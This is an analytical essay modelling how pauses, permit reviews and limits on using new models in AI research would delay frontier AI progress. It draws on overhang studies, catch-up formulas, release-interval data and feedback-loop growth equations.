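AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simplified models of a one-time pause. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, which gives a constant lag. In the second, as soon as the pause ends, developers return to the trend they would have followed without it. If compute would have grown fivefold during a year's pause, they immediately start a run five times as large as their last one. "Overhang" means the extra capability that developers could quickly reach if the restriction ended.

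AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between these models. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP, for example, would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and a pause would reduce all of these. But if chips accumulate during the pause and developers can use them well, progress will be faster for some time afterwards.

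Examples from other technologies would help decide between the models, but they are hard to find. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then brought the technology back to the trend as its inputs kept improving. The search found no good examples.

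Land speed records came closest to returning to their earlier trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a record in 1947, there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and jet-powered cars then raised the record quickly for two years. The record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed.

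Other cases look similar but have different causes. Optical cables paused and then caught up fully, but they paused because engineers needed to make three changes at once to reach the next generation. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. After Prohibition ended in the United States in 1933, people drank less alcohol than before it began, which does not suggest a sudden fall in its price. A LessWrong discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, gives the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but notes that the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

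AI Impacts suggests several reasons catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974 scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA, and when they resumed a year later, they had to follow strict guidelines. A ban also sends investors and researchers to other fields, and it can slow progress in the inputs a field relies on. AI developers are major buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause in AI would probably reduce investment in better chips.

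These reasons apply more to a ban of several years than to a 3-month review. Investors who know when a review will end have less reason to leave, and chip makers would see little change in demand. The search is therefore stronger evidence against full catch-up after a long ban than against partial catch-up after a short wait.

### Gan's model of a late start

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for partial catch-up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it lasts 18 months.

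Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at a speed of

φ(F) × √(compute used for capability research)

The function φ describes how productive research is with a model of capability F. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. A laboratory's compute doubles every 6 months, and half of it goes to capability research. Quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so research capacity (the square root in the formula) doubles every year.

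Compute keeps growing even if the laboratory stops its research. A laboratory that starts τ years late can therefore follow the original path with a smaller share of its compute. Gan calls this the replay identity. If K(u) is the laboratory's compute u years after the beginning of the period, it can be written as

½ × 4^(−τ) × K(τ + u) = ½ × K(u)

After a year's delay, compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of it does the work that half would have done a year earlier. If the laboratory uses only that eighth, every milestone arrives exactly a year late, a constant lag. If it goes back to using half, it progresses faster than it would have at the same stage without the delay and makes up part of the lost time.

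To find out how much, note that each milestone takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. Capacity doubles yearly, so the total after t years is proportional to 2^t − 1. A pause of δ years that begins at date z loses an amount proportional to 2^z × (2^δ − 1), and the laboratory has to make this up later. If a milestone was due at date T, its new date T′ satisfies

2^T′ = 2^T + 2^z × (2^δ − 1)

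For a 12-month pause at the start, z is 0 and δ is 1. The end of the period was due after 1.5 years, so

2^T′ = 2^1.5 + 2^1 − 1 = 3.83

This gives a T′ of 1.94 years, or 23.2 months. After a pause of 12 months, the period ends only 5.2 months late. The delay shrinks gradually over the period:

| Milestone due without a pause | Arrival after a 12-month pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
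| 6 months | 15.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 12 months | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 18 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |

A later pause causes a longer delay because it loses more capacity and leaves less time to recover. If the same pause began at month 12, the period would end 9.3 months late.

The dates do not depend on φ, because the laboratory needs the same total capacity to reach a milestone with or without the pause. This holds only if the laboratory always does research with its own best model, so a rule that delayed the use of new models would change the result.

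Gan takes the scenario's 18-month period from the AI Futures Project and describes the inputs as judgments, not estimates. That group's published forecasts for the same period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The delay also depends on how fast research capacity grows. The 12-month pause would delay the end by 7.6 months if capacity doubled every two years instead of every year, and by the full 12 months if compute stopped growing during the pause.

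*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, applies the same mechanism to two countries that both pause. If the lagging country broke the agreement at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its stock of compute would have grown. Both papers use nearly the same assumptions, so this result is not independent evidence for catch-up.

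### Why repeated waits allow less catch-up

A recurring review interrupts work before developers have fully recovered from the last wait. Gan's formula shows the effect if we add a term for the capacity lost in each pause. Suppose a laboratory has to stop capability research for 6 months in total. A single 6-month pause at the start delays the end of the 18-month period by 2.4 months. Two 3-month pauses, at the start and at month 12, delay it by 3.2 months. Research capacity has doubled by month 12, so the laboratory loses twice as much in the later pause as in the earlier one.

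The difference grows over time. The table compares one 6-month pause with a rule that stops research for the first 3 months of every year. It extends the scenario's growth rate well beyond 18 months, only for illustration.

| Milestone due without a pause | Delay after one 6-month pause | Delay with a 3-month pause every year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 3 years | 0.9 months | 5.3 months |
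| 5 years | 0.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 years | Less than 0.1 months | 5.6 months |

After a single pause, the delay almost disappears because the lost capacity is tiny compared with the laboratory's later capacity. With yearly pauses, the laboratory loses 19 percent of each year's capacity, however large it has grown. The delay settles into a yearly cycle, rising from about 3.6 months just before a pause to 6.6 months just after it. Averaged over the cycle, the lag stays constant.

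The calculation is for a halt to all capability research, which is harsher than the review in the running example, where only large training runs are delayed. But it is lenient in assuming that a laboratory can always make up for lost time with more chips. A developer that must finish and study one model before training the next may be unable to do so.

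## Runs that build on each other: when the delay repeats with every generation

A developer that learns from each model how to build the next may have nothing complete to submit for the next model until it has finished the current one. Each generation then adds another 3 months to the lag.

### The serial formula

Let T be the generation gap, the time between finishing one model and finishing its successor when there is no review. Let k be the factor by which effective compute rises from one generation to the next. After n generations effective compute has grown by a factor of kⁿ, which takes n × T years, so the slope on a logarithmic plot is

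ln k / T

With a review, each generation takes T + τ instead, and the slope falls to

ln k / (T + τ)

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of the old growth rate that remains:

T / (T + τ)

If compute would have grown by a factor of g each year without the delay, it grows by a factor of g^(T / (T + τ)) with it. The exponent is the same for raw and effective compute, provided that the review delays algorithmic progress as much as it delays growth in computation.

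In the running example, a 6-month gap between models means that each has 2.24 (√5) times the compute of the one before. The review lengthens the gap to 9 months, which lowers growth from 5 times a year to 2.9 times a year (5^(6/9)). If the gap is 12 months before the review is added, growth falls to 3.6 times a year, the 20 percent lower slope from the first example. The table follows the 6-month case, starting with a model finished on January 1, 2028.

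| Compute, relative to the first model | Finished without review | Finished with review | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | July 1, 2028 | October 1, 2028 | 3 months |
| 5 times | January 1, 2029 | July 1, 2029 | 6 months |
| 11 times | July 1, 2029 | April 1, 2030 | 9 months |
| 25 times | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031 | 12 months |

The next table gives yearly growth for other gaps and review lengths. Without a review, every entry would be 5.

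| Generation gap | 1-month review | 3-month review | 6-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 24 months | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The slowdown depends only on the ratio of the review time (τ) to the gap between models (T), so a 1-month review of models 2 months apart has the same effect as a 6-month review of models a year apart. A review of fixed length slows developers with short gaps most because they go through more reviews to reach the same milestone. With 3-month reviews, a developer that would otherwise take 2 years to increase compute 25-fold needs two reviews if its models are 12 months apart, which add 6 months. If its models are 2 months apart, it needs twelve reviews, which add 3 years.

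### When the developer can take larger steps

The formula keeps k the same even though the review lengthens the time between runs. But chips accumulate during a review, as they do in the parallel case, and the developer may be able to use them. With a 6-month gap and a 3-month review, runs start 9 months apart. If each run uses all the compute available when it starts, it is 5^0.75, or about 3.3, times as large as the last one instead of 2.2 times. Run size then still grows fivefold a year.

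The frontier then grows at its old rate but in larger, less frequent steps. A new model arrives every 9 months instead of every 6, so the newest one is on average 4.5 months old instead of 3, and the frontier is on average 1.5 months behind where it would be without the delay. If the permit fixes the size of the run on the day of the application, the lag is 3 months longer. In both cases the lag stays constant, even though each model depends on the one before it.

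A developer's growing stock of chips would not be enough for steps this large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in chip sales at 2.5 times a year. If a developer's stock grows at that rate, it doubles over one 9-month cycle, while the run has to become 3.3 times as large. The developer has to make up the remaining factor of 1.7 by training for longer or giving the run a larger share of its chips, as it would to sustain fivefold annual growth without a review.

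### What keeps the step size fixed

Researchers can learn some things only from a finished model. They use small experiments to predict how a large run will turn out, then find out how accurate the prediction was when the run ends. If they can plan only so far beyond their last result, waiting longer doesn't let them plan further. AI Impacts doubts that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause for a similar reason.

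Large jumps also carry engineering risk. A cluster with more chips has more breakdowns, and settings that work at one size can fail at another. With a 12-month gap, a developer that wanted to stay on trend would have to make each run 7.5 times the size of the last instead of 5 times, and a failed run would cost 50% more. Some companies might accept this risk, so it does not rule out large jumps.

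In practice, developers can probably adjust part of each step. Suppose again that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, 5-fold from computation and 3-fold from algorithms. Developers with a 6-month gap can enlarge their runs to stay on the computing trend, but they gain a fixed amount of algorithmic efficiency from studying each finished model. Algorithms then improve by a factor of 3^(6/9), or 2.1, a year, and effective compute grows by a factor of 10.4. The slope is 14 percent lower, compared with 33 percent if the whole step is fixed.

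### A legal cap on each step

A regulator could also fix the step size directly, by approving only runs up to a set multiple of the largest one already completed under a permit. If the multiple is k, growth cannot exceed

ln k / (T + τ)

whatever the supply of chips. A company that doubled its number of data centres during the review could not use them to take a larger step. The table gives the highest yearly growth in compute that such a rule would allow with a 3-month review.

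| Largest permitted step | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 times | 21.5 | 6.3 |

A fourfold cap would not restrain a developer that was growing fivefold a year and released a model every 6 months, but it would slow that developer if it released only one model a year. Developers could therefore partly avoid the cap by taking smaller steps more often, but the review period limits this. Even if training took no time, the growth rate could not exceed ln k / τ, which is equivalent to a factor of 256 a year for a fourfold cap and 5 a year for a cap of 1.5.

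The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. If the multiple were based on the last approved run instead of the last completed one, a developer could apply for the next step on the day it received a permit, before training anything. The gap T would then drop out of the formula, leaving a much higher growth limit of ln k / τ. A regulator could instead raise the compute ceiling a little each day on a published schedule. Growth could not then outpace the schedule for long, and the length of the review would affect only the lag.

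A cap also needs a unit. If it counts only floating-point operations, it doesn't limit gains from better algorithms. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a fourfold cap and a 12-month gap would still allow effective compute to grow 9-fold. A cap on effective compute would avoid this but is harder to measure. One candidate measure is a model's loss, its average error when predicting text, because both better algorithms and more computation reduce it. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes a November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt a common measure of loss for pacing their safety work. In that account, he did not propose a limit per step.

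### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used to check its own models at set multiples of effective compute. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a run. It also promised tests every 3 months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take about 6 months.

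The rule limited how far a model could develop between tests but did not cap growth, because a model that passed could go straight on to the next step. Anthropic also designed the tests so that training could continue while they took place. They were meant to give a warning a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. In the worst case, a model could use up a factor of 4 of that margin before its next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for the evaluation. A run that reached a test on day 40 and continued at constant speed would have used 1.5 times as much compute by day 60, so evaluators would have had 20 days before they held up the run. If a model failed and the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

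According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every 3 months led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so Anthropic changed the interval to 6 months in October 2024. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold step as one of two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. The other was 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy asked for it.

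Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, from July, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every 3 to 6 months, whether or not it has released a new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. The regular checks follow the calendar instead of the size of the step between models, and they don't have to delay development. If Anthropic starts using a new model internally between two reports, it can review that decision afterwards in the next report.

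### When generations partly overlap

Developers can do much of the work on a new model before they finish the last one. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at 1 to 2 years, far longer than a training run, and noted that researchers can keep improving algorithms while a model is training. Officials could use the time outside the training run to read an application, and there is plenty of it.

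If a share s of the review overlaps with other work on the next generation, only the remainder lengthens the gap, and the share of the old growth rate that remains is

T / (T + (1 − s) × τ)

The wait that remains after overlap, (1 − s) × τ, is the added delay from the critical-path formula, and the developer now incurs it once per generation. With a 6-month gap and a 3-month review, an overlap of two thirds leaves 1 month of waiting per generation, and compute grows by a factor of 4.0 a year instead of the 2.9 it would with no overlap. If the overlap is complete, growth doesn't slow.

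The overlap may be almost complete if the regulator accepts a plan for the next model while its predecessor is still in training, but there may be none if the regulator wants to see the predecessor's final test results first. If half a month of waiting remains in each yearly generation, growth falls only to 4.7 times a year, but the waits add up, and a milestone due in ten years arrives 5 months late.

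### How far apart frontier models are

Developers rarely publish their training schedules, so the best evidence on generation gaps comes from release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost 29 months later. GPT-6 followed in September 2026, after about 13 months. The first gap is longer than Forethought's range of 1 to 2 years and the second falls within it, but two intervals from one company are limited evidence.

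Counting smaller version changes gives far shorter gaps. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in nine steps over 467 days, or one every 52 days. This count uses earlier release dates from an Epoch AI table, the list in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), and the November 17 date for GPT-6.2 in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus went from version 4 to 4.8 in five steps, on average 74 days apart. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable line has kept a similar pace, with two steps in the 153 days from June 9 to November 9, 2026.

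Another way to measure the gap is by how long each model stays ahead of all others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of a language model's ability. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead on a different index, from Artificial Analysis.

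Amar Ujala, using an even broader count, reported that four American companies had released 44 models in 2026 by November 18, about one a week, including 12 in the previous six weeks. Many were cheaper or smaller versions of a flagship, often released on the same day, so the 44 models do not form a chain in which each depends on the one before.

The table applies the serial formula to these intervals, assuming a 90-day review with no overlap.

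| Releases that need a new permit | Gap | Yearly growth, down from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 days | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | About 390 days | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 to 4.8 | 74 days | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, every version | 52 days | 1.8 |
| Every new leader on Epoch AI's index | 49 days | 1.8 |

How the law defines a training run can matter more than how long the review takes. If only a new numbered generation needs a permit, a forecaster using the interval between GPT-5 and GPT-6 would expect five years of growth to take a little over six years. If every version needs one, the same growth takes almost 14 years.

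The lower figures are probably too pessimistic. New leaders on Epoch AI's index often come from different companies, and a company does not have to wait for a rival's model before training its own. A developer that needed a permit for every version could also submit several improvements together. If OpenAI combined seven 52-day steps into one, the gap would be about a year, and growth would fall only to about 3.6. Customers would wait longer between updates, but the company would lose much less time to reviews.

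Many recent steps have also been small. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with 150.5 points to 150.0, a difference well within the uncertainty of both scores. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* describes the jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than in GPT-4's time. Frequent releases can make progress seem faster, so when Epoch AI studied whether capabilities have accelerated, it also checked its results using only the main numbered releases and using values interpolated between records.

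The numbered series has a different weakness, because a new number does not stand for a fixed increase in compute. Epoch AI's table puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative and only 3.3 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. At fivefold annual growth, the frontier would have risen almost 50-fold in the 29 months between the two releases. OpenAI evidently made much of the improvement in other ways, so a rule based on training compute alone could have missed it.

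### From slower compute growth to later capabilities

Slower compute growth matters mainly because it postpones improvements in what models can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this effect for a slowdown in company spending. It measures capability by the 50 percent time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. This is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 7 months.

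Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithmic efficiency in turn grows with E, the compute that researchers spend on experiments. Once growth has settled into a steady pattern, this gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

The constant γ, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The ratio λ/β is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises by 1 percent, and the paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. If C and E both grow half as fast, the horizon does too.

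To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic axes, the relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families. Correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute raised this to 95 percent. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not treat evidence from two families as decisive.

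The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and extends it at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability it arrives 7 years later than on the old trend. The more demanding milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period, whereas a constant lag would delay them all equally.

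These dates depend most on the assumption that computing power limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI researchers driving rapid improvement without more compute. Including human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening might indicate, the delays become much longer, and a one-week horizon at 50 percent arrives 7 years late instead of 2. The paper also assumes that compute affects finished models immediately.

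The same model can be used to estimate how a review affects capability. With a 6-month gap and fixed steps, the slope of training compute falls by a third. If experimental compute slowed equally, the horizon would double every 10.5 months instead of every 7. But researchers can continue smaller experiments during the review. If experimental compute grows as before and λ/β is 0.95, the horizon grows only 17 percent more slowly, doubling every 8.4 months. The slowdown would be smaller still if developers ran more experiments on the chips set aside for a delayed run.

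## Models that help build their successors: delay inside a feedback loop

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Better models make this research faster, so a model that arrives late also slows the work on its successors. This happens even if a developer can have many applications under review at once and never has to finish one run before starting the next. The total delay to the frontier can therefore be longer than the review itself.

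### An equation for the loop

Let x(t) be the level of AI that researchers know how to build at time t, measured for instance in effective compute. It rises at the speed

x′(t) = a × e^(γt) × x(t − τ)^φ

Here x(t − τ) is the best AI that researchers may use. Every model waits τ for approval, so the newest approved one reflects what researchers knew how to build τ ago. The exponent φ is the feedback strength. If the AI used in research improves by 1 percent, research speeds up by φ percent. The factor e^(γt) grows at a steady rate γ and represents everything else that speeds up research, such as more staff and more chips for experiments. The constant a sets the starting speed.

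Without the delay, this is close to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, x is the stock of ideas, the number of researchers grows steadily, and φ describes how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that models of this type can explain why the economic growth rate stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

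Economists also have a name for the delay, "time-to-build", meaning the period between investing in a machine or factory and being able to use it. Asea and Zak, and later Bambi, studied growth models that include it. The results in the next two subsections are calculated from the delay equation, not taken from any of these works.

### Feedback weaker than 1

Suppose φ is below 1 and x settles into steady growth at a rate λ, so that x(t) = c × e^(λt). The left side of the equation then grows at rate λ and the right side at γ + φλ. These have to be equal, which gives

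λ = γ / (1 − φ)

The review period does not appear in this formula, so a review of any fixed length leaves long-run growth unchanged. It does affect the constant c, which determines how late everything arrives. Substituting x(t) back into the equation shows that researchers reach each level φτ / (1 − φ) later than they would have without the review. Approval takes another τ, so the approved frontier is late by

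τ + φτ / (1 − φ) = τ / (1 − φ)

Adding up the effects one at a time gives the same result. The review makes each model τ late. Research done with those models falls behind by φτ, which makes the next models later still and sets research back by another φ²τ, and so on. The sum τ + φτ + φ²τ + … is τ / (1 − φ). A 3-month review therefore causes a lag of 6 months if φ is 0.5, and 15 months if φ is 0.8.

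The lag builds up gradually. The table shows how many months late the approved frontier is, assuming that x would have grown fivefold a year without the rule and that researchers are allowed to keep using the models they had when the rule began.

| Time since the rule began | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 years | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
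| 10 years | 3.0 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| Long run | 3 | 6 | 15 |

With φ at 0.8, the lag grows by 5.2 months between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth, and growth over those three years averages only 4.0 times a year. Growth would gradually return to 5 times a year, but that would take more than a decade, so an analyst looking at those three years could easily mistake the review's effect for a permanent slowdown.

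### Feedback of 1 or more

At φ = 1 every round of the loop passes on the full delay. The sum becomes τ + τ + τ + … and never settles, so no constant lag exists. Suppose also that γ is zero, since with φ at 1 any steady increase in staff or chips would make growth accelerate even without a review. The equation is then x′(t) = a × x(t − τ), and x grows at the rate λ that solves

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

Without a delay, λ equals a, and growth of 5 times a year corresponds to a = 1.61. A 3-month delay lowers λ to 1.19, or 3.3 times a year, and a 9-month delay lowers it to 0.85, or 2.3 times a year. With the 3-month delay, a milestone that would otherwise take 10 years would take 13.5 years. The simplest growth model with time-to-build, in which output is proportional to capital and investors save a fixed share of it, gives the same formula.

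These figures assume that new designs would go into use immediately without the review. If training already takes 3 months and growth with that delay is 5 times a year, adding a 3-month review lowers growth to 3.6 times a year instead of 3.3. When φ is below 1, existing delays do not change the lag that the review adds in the long run.

If φ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. Without a delay, x then reaches infinity in a finite time in the equation. If φ is 1.2, other inputs don't grow, and x initially grows at a rate equivalent to fivefold a year, this happens after 3.1 years. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so the result means only that progress would become extremely fast until some limit outside the equation stopped it.

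A fixed delay prevents x from becoming infinite. In any 3-month period, researchers can use only models designed before the period began, so x can rise only by a finite amount. Growth still accelerates. With φ = 1.2 and a 3-month review, x grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.7-fold in the second, 7-fold in the third and 13-fold in the fourth. Even so, the review delays later milestones more than earlier ones. Researchers reach 120 times the starting level 13 months later than they would have without the review, and 1,600 times the starting level 19 months later.

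### Training runs can shrink, but a legal period cannot

Training also delays the use of new ideas, with or without government review. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether this delay would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI has taken over all AI research and progress accelerates through better software alone. He answers with a theoretical argument and a simulation, which give quite different results.

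In the theoretical argument, software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of improvement doubles. This is a rough median, and Davidson thinks the true number could be as low as 2 or above 10. Five doublings correspond to φ = 1.2 in the delay equation with the delay removed. But doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires training each model in half the time, which the developer can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed from five to six, and progress still accelerates.

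Retraining has a larger effect if acceleration would have been very fast without it. It requires two doublings where one would have been enough. Davidson also assumes that a company can spread the computation over enough chips to shorten training. If it can't, training would delay progress much more.

The simulation starts just after a company has trained a fully capable AI researcher in a 100-day run. Without retraining, better algorithms help immediately and all the computing power goes into finding them. With retraining, half the computing power goes into continually retraining the AI. If software doubles three times before the pace of software progress doubles, the simulated explosion takes 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Retraining also makes the explosion take about three times as long under other settings, for example 27 months instead of 8.

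The simulation gives a longer delay because it begins with 100-day training runs when software is already improving ten times as fast as in early 2025. The theoretical argument assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so training is already quick by then. Davidson tested this explanation by starting the simulation with a 30-day run, and the 16 months fell to 10. Retraining is thus a bigger obstacle if AI takes over research suddenly rather than gradually.

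A legal review period does not shrink when software improves. Eth and Davidson describe a company whose runs take two months and whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient. It could use a factor of 3 of that gain to shorten its runs to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train better models. With a 3-month review before each run, the time from application to finished model would fall only from 5 months to 3.7.

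The next table applies this to a developer that builds one model after another, needs 12 months for each and then waits 3 months for approval. As AI speeds up the development work, the wait takes up a larger share of the cycle.

| Development work speeds up by | Cycle without review | Cycle with review | Speed-up of the reviewed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 months | 15 months | 1 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 9 months | 1.7 times |
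| 4 times | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 4.2 months | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 0.12 months | 3.12 months | 4.8 times |

If each model improves on the last by the same amount, the cycle with review can never run more than five times as fast as it did at the start. A review that lowers growth by a fifth today could therefore lower it by much more once AI does most of the research. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually leave out such delays. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Its scenario explicitly excludes pauses to understand new developments, ensure safety or assess legal risk.

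Faster software progress can also exempt training runs from review. With algorithms 30 times as efficient, a company could match a model of 10²⁷ FLOP with a run of about 3 × 10²⁵, below a threshold of 10²⁶. Eth and Davidson warn that measures based on computing power would soon become outdated for leading developers in an intelligence explosion. To keep the delay τ in the feedback loop, a regulator would have to lower the threshold or also measure capability.

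### Limits on the models that do research

Some proposals would slow the loop without delaying training. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies wait at least some number of months, perhaps 9, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. A company could still train a more capable model and sell it to customers. Outside users might have a model for months before the company's own researchers could use it in their work.

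AI Futures Project argues that the rule would have larger effects if AI progress became very fast, which it also considers the more dangerous case. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. Based on its modelling, the group projects that progress under the rule would be faster at lower capability levels, and slower at higher ones, than under limits on how much computing power goes into research.

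The delay equation supports the claim about fast progress. Under this rule, a new model needs no approval, so the frontier is set back only by the delay that passes through research, φτ / (1 − φ). The table compares this long-run lag with the lag from a training permit that takes 3 months, assuming that researchers would otherwise use each new model immediately.

| Feedback strength φ | 3-month permit to train | 9-month limit on research use |
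|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 0 months |
| 0.2 | 3.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 36 months |

The permit causes a longer lag than the limit on research use if φ is below one third, and a shorter one if φ is higher. With no feedback, a permit would still make every model late, but a limit on research use would have no effect.

The wait in Amodei's outline also applies only to using new models in research. With φ at 0.5, a 90-day wait of this kind would set the frontier back about 3 months, half as much as a 90-day wait for a permit.

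Enforcement would be harder than for a training permit because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and judge whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project considers this feasible with some practice. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. A training permit would still require the regulator to know which runs are taking place.

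Gan simulated a limit on research use in the 18-month scenario described earlier. The laboratory does its research with the model it had 21 months before, and no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Gan chose 21 months to produce exactly this delay, which is the time a rival country is supposed to need to catch up. The simulation therefore shows how old the research models would have to be for the rule to cause a 12-month delay, not how much delay to expect from such a rule. In a slower scenario lasting 36 months, the models would have to be 22 months old to cause the same delay.

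In Gan's equations, a 21-month lag lengthens the period by only 12 months because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing. For the first 21 months, the laboratory relies on models from before the period began. After that, it uses models at most about 1.3 times as productive as the one it started with, whereas at full speed productivity rises tenfold. Even if research productivity stayed at its starting value, the whole period would take 30 months, also 12 months longer than at full speed. In this scenario, growth in computing power limits how much time a rule can gain by restricting AI researchers.

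The delay falls mostly in the later months, when the newest model is furthest ahead of the older ones. In the paper on agreements between countries, Gan finds that this timing can be a disadvantage if only one country adopts the rule. A rival that doesn't slow down can catch up when capabilities are already high.

### How strong the loop is now

Whether a review causes a constant lag or slower growth depends on whether φ is below 1. The closest published estimates are of a related number, r, which measures the returns to software research. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

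They illustrate this with AI researchers that write papers. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and the second takes six. The company can run twice as many AI researchers after the first doubling, but they have three times as much work to do, so the second doubling takes longer. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the larger workforce finishes it faster than the first, and progress speeds up.

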